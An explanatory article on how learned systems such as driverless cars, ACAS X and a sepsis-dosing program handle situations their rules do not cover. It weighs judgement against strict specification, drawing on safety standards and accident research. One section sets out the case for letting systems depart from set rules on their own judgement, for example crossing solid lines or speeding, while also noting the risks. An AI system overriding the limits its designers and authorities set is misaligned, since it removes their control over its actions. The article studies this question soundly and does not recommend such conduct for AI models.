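# Safety and accountability of learned decision systems that act outside their specified rules

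## What it means for a learned system to act outside its rules

A learned decision system is a machine or program that chooses actions through training or optimisation, rather than by following instructions written by hand for each case. Examples include the software that steers a driverless taxi and a hospital program that recommends drug doses after training on old patient records. Such systems work under rules such as traffic law, clinical guidelines or an engineer's list of requirements. Eventually they encounter a situation where the rules don't apply, conflict, or require something a sensible person would reject. The system still has to do something, and even stopping can have consequences, as it does for a car on a busy road.

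A system's *specification* states explicitly what it should do and under what conditions. Its *policy* maps what it observes to the action it takes. In a conventional program, the policy closely follows the specification because a programmer turns each requirement into code. In a learned system, the policy comes out of training and nobody writes it down. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a sense-plan-act loop in which software uses sensor readings to model the surroundings and the system itself, a planner picks an action, and the brakes or steering carry it out. Often only part of this loop is learned. Neural networks commonly do the sensing, while ordinary control software may still do the planning.

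A driving system also has an *operational design domain*. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines this as the operating conditions "under which a given driving automation system" is designed to function. These include limits of place, weather and time of day. Another vocabulary's entry for the term gives the example of a feature that drives only on well-kept, access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The domain describes conditions rather than events such as a van breaking down, so a car can stay inside its domain and still meet a situation its rules don't cover.

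### Why designers use learning

Traditional software suits tasks that someone can write out as "if X happens, then do Y". People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody can state, in terms of pixel brightness, what all pedestrians have in common that no road sign shares. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) gives two reasons for using machine learning where safety is at stake: some functions are impossible to program, and a trained model can perform well on inputs that were not in its training data.

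For recognition tasks, the training data replaces the missing instructions, hence the slogan "data is the new specification", which Bensalem and colleagues cite. For control tasks, the designer usually has to convert the requirements into a reward, a number the system is trained to increase.

Converting what people want into something a program can compute can lose a good deal. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes AI Clinician, a program that advises intensive-care doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The program uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then picks each dose from a five-point scale, working in four-hour windows. The doctors want to treat and cure the patient, but the program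 searches for actions with a high predicted chance of moving the patient towards higher-scoring states. It ignores the patient's history and cannot examine anyone. Because the body loses some fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, the program may recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor at the bedside could see was already waterlogged.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification says. All large engineering projects have such a gap, but Burton and colleagues give three reasons why it is unusually large in autonomous systems.

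A system's specification can be incomplete because its environment is open. A city street has more kinds of road users, behaving in more ways, than any specification can list, and the street keeps changing after the specification is written. People may also start to behave differently in response to driverless cars. Hospitals pose the same problem, because new bacteria and treatments appear and doctors disagree about best practice.

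The complexity of the system itself is another source of unpredictability. A driverless car combines several types of sensor because each has weaknesses, but the software that reconciles their readings becomes hard to predict. The car also has an incomplete picture of its surroundings, which limits the situations it can react to properly.

The remaining cause is that people hand decisions over to the system. Designers of a driverless car have to specify the interpretation, ethical judgement and working knowledge of the law that designers of an ordinary car could leave to the driver. Even an adviser such as AI Clinician takes over part of the decision, since a busy doctor may stop questioning its advice.

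The semantic gap can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions, but ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards that arise from malfunctions. Burton and colleagues link the semantic gap to a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame for a harm, and a liability gap, where the victim cannot recover compensation.

When nobody can write the specification, a system can instead learn the behaviour from examples. Burton and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch", because developers who avoid the difficulty of specifying the intended behaviour must still show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They illustrate this with two consecutive video frames that look identical to a person. In the first, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the second, it gives the same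 object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. A reviewer could not have found this error by reading the code, because it isn't in any line of the code.

The usual measure of a classifier's reliability makes the point more exactly. In slightly simplified notation, Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a trained network N as

G = Σ O(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

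where the sum runs over every possible input x, O(x) is the probability of meeting that input in use, f(x) is the correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. G is then the chance of a wrong answer on a random occasion. To calculate it, an engineer needs both O and f. In an open environment nobody knows O with any precision, least of all for rare events. And f presupposes that every input has a correct answer which somebody could supply. For "is this a pedestrian?" that is mostly fair. For "should the car cross the line here?" it may be the very thing in dispute.

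Designers can narrow the gap by confining the car to mapped districts or to motorways without overtaking, adding redundant sensors, keeping a human supervisor, or having the car pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Burton and colleagues observe that most of these measures restrict what the system was meant to do, and that the extra sensors add cost.

### A stalled van and a solid line

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a van that has broken down on a two-way road with a solid centre line. The lane is too narrow to pass the van without crossing the line. Burton and colleagues use nearly the same case and point out that rigid obedience is also risky, because other drivers do not expect it and may run into the back of the car.

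In Britain, a car blocked by a stationary vehicle can sometimes cross a solid white line without breaking a rule. Rule 129, in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, allows a driver to cross the line if necessary to pass the vehicle, provided the road is clear. German law has a similar exception, but it comes from court decisions. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a paper in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), describes how legal experts went through 173 court decisions on the solid line. The regulation contains two norms, and the courts' additions brought the total to 16. One addition lets a driver cross to pass a vehicle that is parked, or has stopped for more than a short time, if this endangers nobody. A specification copied only from the written German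 regulation would therefore misstate the law, even if the car followed it exactly.

California's rule on crossing double yellow lines is stricter. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* makes exceptions for certain left turns and U-turns and for lanes that signs have reassigned, but not for passing a stopped vehicle. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* allows drivers to cross when signs direct them over because one side of the road is blocked, but there are no such signs around a van that has just broken down.

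Whether passing the van falls outside the rules depends on where the van is. When it does, or when the details of the case change, people tend to confuse four different things.

An *uncovered case* is a situation to which no rule in the specification applies. Suppose the van's handbrake fails and the van starts to roll slowly back towards the car. A specification built around lane markings, following distances and parked vehicles may contain nothing on whether the car should reverse, or how far. Traffic law leaves fewer cases uncovered because it includes catch-all duties, such as rule 144 of the Highway Code, which forbids driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users". That rule applies when the van rolls back, but it does not specify which way the car should move. Uncovered cases can also be undramatic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically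 Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that existing guidelines deal with critical events and leave out many of the ethically awkward situations in everyday driving.

In a *rule conflict*, two applicable rules cannot both be followed. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports an example very similar to the van, given by Chris Ludwick, a product director at the robotaxi company Waymo. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, and they should not obstruct traffic. A person behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This is a conflict only if a car held up by a truck legally counts as obstructing traffic. If it doesn't, only the double yellow line rule applies, the car breaks it, and the case belongs under the next heading.

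A *deliberate departure* breaks a clear rule because the system, or its designer, ranks another aim higher. The Californian car detects the solid line and crosses it anyway, to keep traffic moving or to avoid a collision from behind. Usually the designer has done the ranking. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing road rules in logic that shares its main title with the work of Burton's group, notes that a human driver can weigh up a violation and a fine on the spot, whereas a driverless car's general rules of behaviour have to be settled when it is built. But if a policy trained on human driving crosses solid lines because the humans did, it is not obvious that anybody ranked one aim above another, and "deliberate" may be the wrong word.

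In a *mistaken violation*, the system fails to recognise that a rule applies. Worn paint might lead the car to classify the solid line as broken. The car might also classify the van as stalled when it is only waiting in a queue. The German exception does not apply in that case, because a court in Hamm held in 1960 that a momentary obstacle does not justify crossing. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), a road test of production cars against British rules, found that one car's lane-change function would have taken it over a double solid centre line.

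A departure from the rules and a mistake can look the same to a bystander, and a single trip can include both. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that crossed a solid line to overtake people on electric scooters and unicycles. A video showed it in the opposite lane for almost two blocks, with traffic coming the other way. The company said the car crossed to avoid risk, but admitted that it had stayed in that lane "longer than necessary".

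Telling the two apart takes evidence from inside the system. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) credits Manas and Paschke with one method, which is to encode the exception alongside the rule so that the car's log records whether the conditions for crossing were met. Manufacturers have a practical reason to make this distinction. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

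### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

Some systems stop learning before anyone uses them, so a car meets the stalled van with the same frozen policy that the engineers tested. Others keep adjusting their policy based on what they encounter in use. A car of this kind that passed one van without trouble might become more likely to pass the next, and the test results would then describe an earlier version of it. Rueß and Burton count the way self-learning systems change over time as one of the sources of uncertainty that a safety argument has to address.

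Many systems fall between the two. Waymo told Bindley that it changes its cars' behaviour through regular software updates, and it has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". A car updated this way can stay fixed between updates and still drive quite differently from one year to the next, but the company decides on each change and can test it before release.

The semantic gap can still change after the policy is frozen. Sepsis treatment has been moving gradually from fluids towards vasopressors, so a program that keeps giving the same advice can drift away from what doctors intend. Continued learning might correct that, or it might change the system's behaviour in ways nobody has checked.

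### Five positions on what the system should do

The first position is that the system should use judgement, and pass the van if crossing the line is safer than waiting behind it. The second is that it should act only as specified and otherwise come to a safe stop, even if that leaves it stuck behind the van. The third is that designers should rank the rules in advance so that every exception is explicit. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks "do not cross solid lane line" second of six rules, and its planner relaxes lower-ranked rules first. The fourth lets the learned controller propose any action, as long as a simpler, independently verified component can override it before the car pulls out into oncoming traffic. The fifth refers the decision to a person, who looks at the van through the car's cameras and tells the car whether to go round.

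## The case for letting systems depart from rules to prevent accidents

People write safety rules in advance, with particular situations in mind. In a different situation, obeying a rule can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The first position therefore holds that a system that can detect this and find a safer action should take that action, and that a designer who forbids it accepts some avoidable accidents. On this view, the driverless car may pass the stalled van when crossing the line is safer than waiting. Much of the evidence for this position comes from research on people who depart from procedures at work.

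### Procedures that made things worse

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The emergency procedure required everyone to muster in the galley of the accommodation block, near the top of the platform. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* recounts that most of the men gathered in the block to wait for rescue. The block fell into the sea at 11:50 pm, less than two hours after the first explosion, and none of the men inside survived. A group of divers had ignored the instruction and gone down to the bottom of the platform, where they used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, and smoke inhalation killed 109 of the others.

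The divers' escape is weak evidence by itself, since some people survive most disasters whatever they do. The public inquiry offers better evidence. Its chairman, Lord Cullen, concluded that fewer men might have died in the accommodation if someone had told them to get out however they could, the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Nobody gave that order, and Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes the crew waiting "for instructions that never came". The muster rule was reasonable, because it suits any emergency in which help arrives before the fire does. Leaving was also dangerous, and one man who jumped was on fire as he fell for six seconds.

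The psychologist James Reason uses the Piper Alpha disaster to argue that neither obeying nor breaking a rule is good or bad in itself. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008) sorts behaviour into twelve varieties by whether a rule exists, whether it suits the situation, whether the person follows it, whether the action was psychologically rewarding, and whether the person meant harm. The last two criteria matter less for a machine, and dropping them leaves far fewer varieties.

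| | The rule is followed | The rule is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule suits the situation** | Correct compliance | Mistaken circumvention (the Chernobyl operators) |
| **The rule does not suit it** | Mistaken compliance (the men who mustered on Piper Alpha) | Correct violation (the divers) |
| **No rule exists** | Improvisation, correct or mistaken | Improvisation, correct or mistaken |

At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators shut down one safety system after another to finish an electrical test, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor. They knew they were departing from procedure but wrongly thought it was safe. This differs from the mistaken violation described earlier, where a system fails to notice that a rule applies.

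Reason is inconsistent about what makes a violation correct. His definition depends on how accurately the person perceives the hazard. But when he discusses Nelson, who won the Battle of Copenhagen after ignoring an order to disengage, he concedes that usually only the outcome of a battle shows whether a violation was correct. The definition is the better test for a car. A car that crosses a solid line on poor evidence has made a bad decision even if the road happens to be clear, and it will sooner or later make the same decision when a lorry is coming.

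Rules can also become unworkable as organisations amend them. After an accident, an organisation often prohibits some action that contributed to it. Each amendment leaves fewer permitted actions, but the job may still require as many as before. British Rail, for example, prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Sometimes, though, the coupling shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed. That happened only for a moment as the wagons met, so shunters had to break the rule to join those wagons immediately.

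Shunters died doing this every year. Reason concludes that the violation itself need not hurt anyone, but it puts the person where the next error can be fatal. A car that pulls into the opposite lane to pass a van is similarly exposed. Crossing may be the right decision, but misjudging an oncoming car's speed is far more dangerous there than in the car's own lane.

### Failing to adapt and adapting badly

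*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot specify all the circumstances in which it applies, and safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt it.

Dekker favours the second view for several reasons. Investigators often find that somebody broke a procedure before an accident, but people may break procedures just as often when nothing goes wrong, and nobody investigates those cases. Workers can deliberately disrupt an employer by following every rule exactly. Crews on American aircraft carriers work with few written procedures for some of their riskiest operations and have a remarkable safety record. In the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who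 obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

This does not mean that people should adapt freely. Dekker's main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. When smoke entered the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early so that the plane would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and kept working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The checklists became less relevant as the fire spread, but the crew did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was, or whether they could land without dumping fuel.

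People in that position can fail by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits or by departing from one because they misread the situation, and others will blame them either way. Stricter enforcement makes people wait for more evidence before departing, and in an emergency they may not have time to collect it. Looser enforcement leads more people to depart because they have misread the situation. Only better judgement reduces both kinds of failure, so Dekker tells organisations to train people in when and how to adapt.

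An engineer who sets how certain a car must be before it crosses a solid line faces the same trade-off, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. The case for letting a system use judgement therefore depends on how good its judgement is, and the human benchmark is not very high. Reason's impression is that the very best trouble-shooters get it right about half the time. He thinks they stand out because they prepare mentally, rehearsing possible accidents in their imagination or on a simulator and thinking about how small failures might combine. Computers can rehearse accidents in this way on a scale that no person could match.

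### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Aviation has already tried something similar. Large commercial aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. Engineers wrote the logic of the current version, TCAS II, by hand. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that TCAS has substantially cut the risk of collision, but that its logic is hard to modify and does not easily accept new kinds of surveillance data.

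Its intended replacement, ACAS X, works differently. The engineers don't write down when to alert. They describe how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and they put a cost on each thing they want to avoid. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation in the model. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, describe the approach as a Markov decision process, which means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. The computer solves it by dynamic programming, using a formula known as the Bellman recursion:

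V<sub>t</sub>(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V<sub>t+1</sub>(s′) ]

Here V<sub>t</sub>(s) is the lowest expected total cost from situation s at time t. The immediate cost of action a is c(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one step later. The sum covers every possible next situation. The computer starts at the end of the encounter, when the aircraft have either collided or missed each other, and works backwards one step at a time.

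Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01, because alerts startle pilots and disrupt traffic. The risk of collision is 0.03 without an alert and 0.005 with one. The expected penalty is then 0.03 for staying silent and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 for alerting, so the computer issues the alert.

Suppose that one time step earlier, there is a one-in-five chance that the aircraft will reach the situation just described, and that otherwise they will pass well clear. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003, while alerting immediately has a cost of at least 0.01, so the system waits. No engineer wrote a rule against early alerts. Waiting has the lower expected cost because the system can still alert at the next step if the danger grows.

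Real encounters are harder because noisy sensors leave the positions and speeds of the aircraft uncertain, and pilots behave in different ways (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). In flight, ACAS X estimates the other aircraft's position and speed, compares the costs of the possible actions, and recommends one.

The evidence that this works comes largely from simulation. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a description by a Massachusetts computing centre, billions of hours of virtual test flights have led to far fewer nuisance alerts and better safety. Simulation is hard to avoid because, at Kuchar and Drumm's rate, a billion hours of ordinary flying would contain only about ten collisions, too few to tell a good design from a slightly better one. But simulated results are only as reliable as the model behind them. Earlier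 work on the new logic assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same way, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently. In the toy case, the alert is worth issuing only if pilots follow it more than 40% of the time.

ACAS X is a precedent for leaving individual decisions to a calculation in a field where mistakes kill people, but not for a car that crosses a solid line, because ACAS X breaks no rules. The system still depends on the engineers' judgement, since they chose the costs. If they raised the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.03, alerting in the toy case would cost 0.035 against 0.03 for silence, and the system would not warn the same two aircraft. For a car, the costs would have to include one for breaking the law.

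### Speeding and mounting the pavement

In 2020 Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues made twenty recommendations to the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles. The first is that these vehicles should at least not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, and the fourth is to consider carefully when they might be allowed to break traffic rules. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) take up the fourth in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on the recommendations, so it elaborates the idea more than it independently checks it.

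One argument for letting systems depart from rules is that traffic law already relies on drivers' discretion. It requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and a sensible driver may edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. Software that obeyed every specific rule without exception would lack this discretion.

Reed and colleagues went through responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales to find out where people would allow exceptions. The commission, which reviews the law there, had asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. It received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities, law firms, private individuals and others.

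The respondents disagreed about speeding. Some would never allow it, because they feared that any tolerance would become the real limit and thought that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow it for at most five or ten seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived or to slow smoothly into a lower limit. Some wanted automated cars to keep pace with surrounding traffic, because drivers frustrated by a slow car are tempted into risky overtaking, but nobody wanted the cars to go much faster than the limit.

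Support for letting self-driving vehicles mount the pavement fell as the reason became less urgent. A majority would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although under the Highway Code human drivers should avoid doing that. Only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never accept it, because children and disabled people on the pavement might be unable to get out of the way.

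People who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample, so the proportions are weak evidence of public opinion. Their disagreement is more informative, because these were two of the simplest possible cases and respondents were divided even when the aim was to avoid a crash. British law doesn't settle the matter either. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses driving off the road to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, but the Law Commission found very little case law on what that covers. A car relying on the exception would still have to recognise an emergency.

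### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues propose that governments write an *ethical goal function*, a mathematical statement of how good or bad different kinds of behaviour are. Every automated vehicle would use it to choose its actions. The function would serve the same purpose as the costs of 1 and 0.01 in the toy case. Learned components would recognise objects and handle routine tasks such as keeping in lane, while a layer designed by people would supervise them, using the goal function to judge what is good or bad. To choose a speed, the car would weigh collision risk, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, then pick the speed with the best score, even if it exceeded the limit.

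Reed and colleagues want legislators to set the function after public consultation because legislators, unlike carmakers, answer to voters. Without such a function, they expect cars of different brands to behave differently in the same emergency. Governments could vary the function from country to country and revise it as evidence comes in, but car owners could not change it. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how far the car should favour their safety over other people's. After a crash, the manufacturer could use the function to show why the car acted as it did.

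This answers one common complaint about machine judgement, that nobody can say whose judgement it is. But Reed and colleagues do not supply a function, and they acknowledge that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not either. They offer a framework called augmented utilitarianism, which scores the agent, the action and the way observers see it, as well as the outcome. The framework leaves society to set the values, which would mean turning the consultation's disagreements about the kerb into numbers.

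It is also unclear when the function should apply. If it applied only in exceptional situations, someone would have to define those situations beforehand, and Reed and colleagues admit that this is close to impossible for events that are by nature unexpected. If it applied all the time, the speed limit would become one consideration among several, and a car might exceed it in ordinary driving because the function rated speeding slightly better. A heavy penalty for breaking rules would make that rarer, but the heavier the penalty, the closer the design comes to the third position, which is to rank the rules in advance.

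### Overtaking a cyclist across a double line

Most rule departures open to a car are less dramatic than mounting the pavement. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They showed the experts a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

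The only expert who said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one who specialised in law. At least six said it should overtake. They argued that a car trailing a cyclist for a long time makes the cyclist nervous, holds up traffic and provokes other drivers. Several considered overtaking both safer and quicker.

This result may overstate the experts' support for judgement, because the interviewers asked them to predict what would happen, and only some volunteered a view on what should happen. Several predicted that a human driver would take the wheel and overtake, which is not an option in an empty robotaxi. The classification is also a little uncertain, because Suryana and colleagues list one expert among those who favoured overtaking but elsewhere describe the same expert as an advocate of strict rule-following.

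They draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. The car should do what is practical when strict compliance would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Compliance stays the default, with limited departures when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

The second guideline goes well beyond preventing accidents, since it would let a car break the law to save its passenger time. It also depends heavily on the proviso. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to overtake, so an opposite lane that looks empty to the car's cameras may soon have traffic in it. Waiting and crossing both carry some risk, so no option fully maintains safety. A usable guideline would have to specify how much extra risk the car may take, and for what purpose.

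### Predictability and rare events

Other road users stay safe partly by predicting what a car will do next. Reed and colleagues concede this, and suggest that a car that surprises people might therefore be driving without reasonable consideration, even if its action was meant to reduce risk. If people expect automated cars always to stop at red lights, a car that sometimes doesn't stop creates a new hazard.

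A car that obeys the rules is not always predictable, which weakens the objection to letting it depart from them. Drivers expect the car ahead to behave as cars usually do, and that often differs from what the law requires. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Noah Goodall in which other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall suspected that this was partly because of the way automated cars stop at junctions.

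Matching local driving habits can be a problem because some of them are dangerous. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted cars to follow the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would add risk, but to obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them. A flaw in a shared policy can also send every car in the fleet across the line in the same circumstances, whereas a person who misjudges a gap makes a single mistake.

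A second objection to learning from experience is that crashes are rare, so even a very large collection of driving data contains few examples of moments when breaking a rule would have prevented one. Reed and colleagues raise this objection, although they favour departures from the rules. They add that a car trained on examples will not learn the values behind them, and so will have nothing to guide it in a new situation. This claim about values rests largely on a 2020 doctoral dissertation and describes the AI of that time.

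Reed and colleagues recommend using simulation to test goal functions on rare events, for which data are scarce. Simulation worked well for ACAS X because the problem is small. The system tracks the position and speed of nearby aircraft, it has only a few manoeuvres to recommend, and engineers understand how aircraft move. The engineers still had to correct their assumptions about pilots, who are trained and respond to a standard instruction. A car deciding whether to mount the pavement has to predict the behaviour of people who have no training and have received no instruction, such as a child who may run towards the car or away from it.

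## The case for acting only as specified and stopping otherwise

The second position is that a machine should not work out its own response to a situation nobody foresaw, because engineers can test only specified responses before the machine goes into use. On this view, a driverless car behind a stalled van may do only what its designers specified and an authority approved, even if that means waiting.

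The reasoning comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can injure people. It developed around industrial machinery, and much of the argument about driverless cars is about how far it applies to them.

### From a list of hazards to approval

Engineers in this field work in a fixed order. They list the ways a machine could hurt someone, specify a response to each, verify that the machine responds as specified, and submit the results for approval. After approval, they control every change, because any change may invalidate the test results.

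Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the European approach to machinery safety. Designers first try to remove the hazard, for instance by fitting a weaker engine so that moving parts cannot hit anyone hard. If that fails, they add a protective mechanism, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone reaches in. Warnings come last, because a mechanism that copes with misuse is better than a sign forbidding it.

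The protective mechanism can fail too. A light barrier may fail to trigger or may trigger at the wrong moment, and Adler and Klaes point out that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be dangerous. Engineers rate the risk of each failure and convert the rating into a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, prescribes stricter development measures for higher levels.

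This procedure also leaves a record that investigators can use after an accident to check whether the engineers missed the hazard, specified the wrong response, tested it badly or approved a careless change. If the machine improvised, investigators have no specified response to compare its action with.

An emergency stop is easier to specify than a more complex response. For a stop, an engineer mainly needs the robot to detect that something is in the way. For a swerve around a person, the engineer also has to predict how that person and everything else nearby will move, and to know what the sensors might miss. Each prediction adds assumptions, so the robot can carry out the swerve exactly as specified and still hit a cyclist because the engineer did not consider cyclists. Adler and Klaes also describe a drawback of simple rules: a machine that does not adjust to its situation is usually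 slower, or out of action more often, than it needs to be. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safer beside a person but wastes time when nobody is there.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it requires a manufacturer to plan for broken camera wiring but gives little guidance for cases where the camera works and the network misreads the image.

ISO 21448, the standard for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), deals with such misreadings. It covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for some situations. Engineers look for conditions that trigger a wrong response, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and either improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They also test for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet. The early version, ISO/PAS 21448, covered driver assistance, where a person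 is still watching the road. Adler and Klaes note that it included a caution that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers driverless cars.

UL 4600, an American standard written with driverless vehicles in mind, requires the developer to make a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It includes long lists of things the argument should consider, but it does not prescribe technical measures.

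These standards require the developer to show that whatever a car does behind a stalled van will be safe enough, but none of them specifies what it should do.

### Artificial intelligence and integrity levels

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any integrity level except the lowest. A bigger problem for learned systems is that the standard's tables match safety measures to the steps of ordinary software development, which are quite different from the steps engineers follow to develop a neural network.

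Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to solving this with new tables for AI. Functional safety standards don't state how effective the existing software measures are, so nobody can show that a new measure for AI is equally effective. The networks are also too unreliable. A level 4 safety function should fail at most once in 10,000 times it has to act. In 2022, networks doing common classification tasks typically got between one answer in ten and one in 1,000 wrong, so even the best of them erred ten times as often as level 4 allows.

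That comparison is rough. The standard applies its numerical targets to random hardware faults, not software, and one misread video frame need not cause a crash, since another arrives a moment later. But the errors are not independent, so a network that misses a person in an unusual costume in one frame may well miss the same person in the next twenty.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, adds some of the missing steps. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a trained component, how to judge whether the training data are good and complete enough, and what evidence the developer should collect. Like UL 4600, it relies on someone making an argument for the particular product.

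### A safety case for a warehouse robot

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 already requires one. Adler and Klaes want safety cases to replace the standard's tables, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed every step of a standard without seeing why those steps make the product safe. The committee that wrote the standard had reasons for those steps, but they may hold only for simple safety functions.

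Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse. A learned planner chooses its route, and a network attached to an infrared camera looks for workers. The robot travels at no more than 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. At top speed, it rolls 0.3 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, and stops after 1.2 seconds. In that time, a worker walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. To stop before reaching the worker, the robot has to detect them from at least 0.3 + 0.75 + 1.8 = 2.85 metres away.

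| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot stops before it touches a worker who is walking |
| Argument | It detects workers from 3 metres away and needs only 2.85 metres |
| Evidence | Detection tests with workers in many postures; braking tests with a full load |
| Assumptions | Workers are warm enough for the camera to see; nobody moves faster than a walk |

The argument holds for any route the robot's planner might choose, as long as the speed limit and the brakes work, even though nobody has listed the robot's decisions. When engineers can't enumerate a system's decisions, they can base the safety case on a claim that covers all of them.

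The assumptions are the weakest part of this case, and writing them down lets other people challenge them. The assumption about warmth comes from Adler and Klaes, who observe that thick clothing might hide a worker from an infrared camera, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. The assumption about walking fails if someone rides through on a bicycle. At 5 metres per second, the cyclist covers 6 metres while the robot is stopping, and the robot would need to detect the cyclist from 7.05 metres away.

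Automated vehicles on city streets must handle cyclists and people in all kinds of clothing. In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton and colleagues reported that engineers had not agreed on how to structure a convincing safety case for highly automated driving, or on how much remaining risk was acceptable.

Sometimes the evidence is hard to collect. The ideal test of AI Clinician, the program that recommends doses for sepsis patients, would compare patients treated on its advice with patients given standard treatment. That is ethically awkward because following the advice might harm patients. Its developers instead used the records of past patients to estimate how well the advice would have worked. This required treating each doctor's decision as if it depended only on the patient's current electronic record, but Burton and colleagues point out that doctors don't decide that way. An engineer who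 holds the second position would conclude that such a program isn't ready to act alone, however good its estimated results are.

### Changing a system after approval

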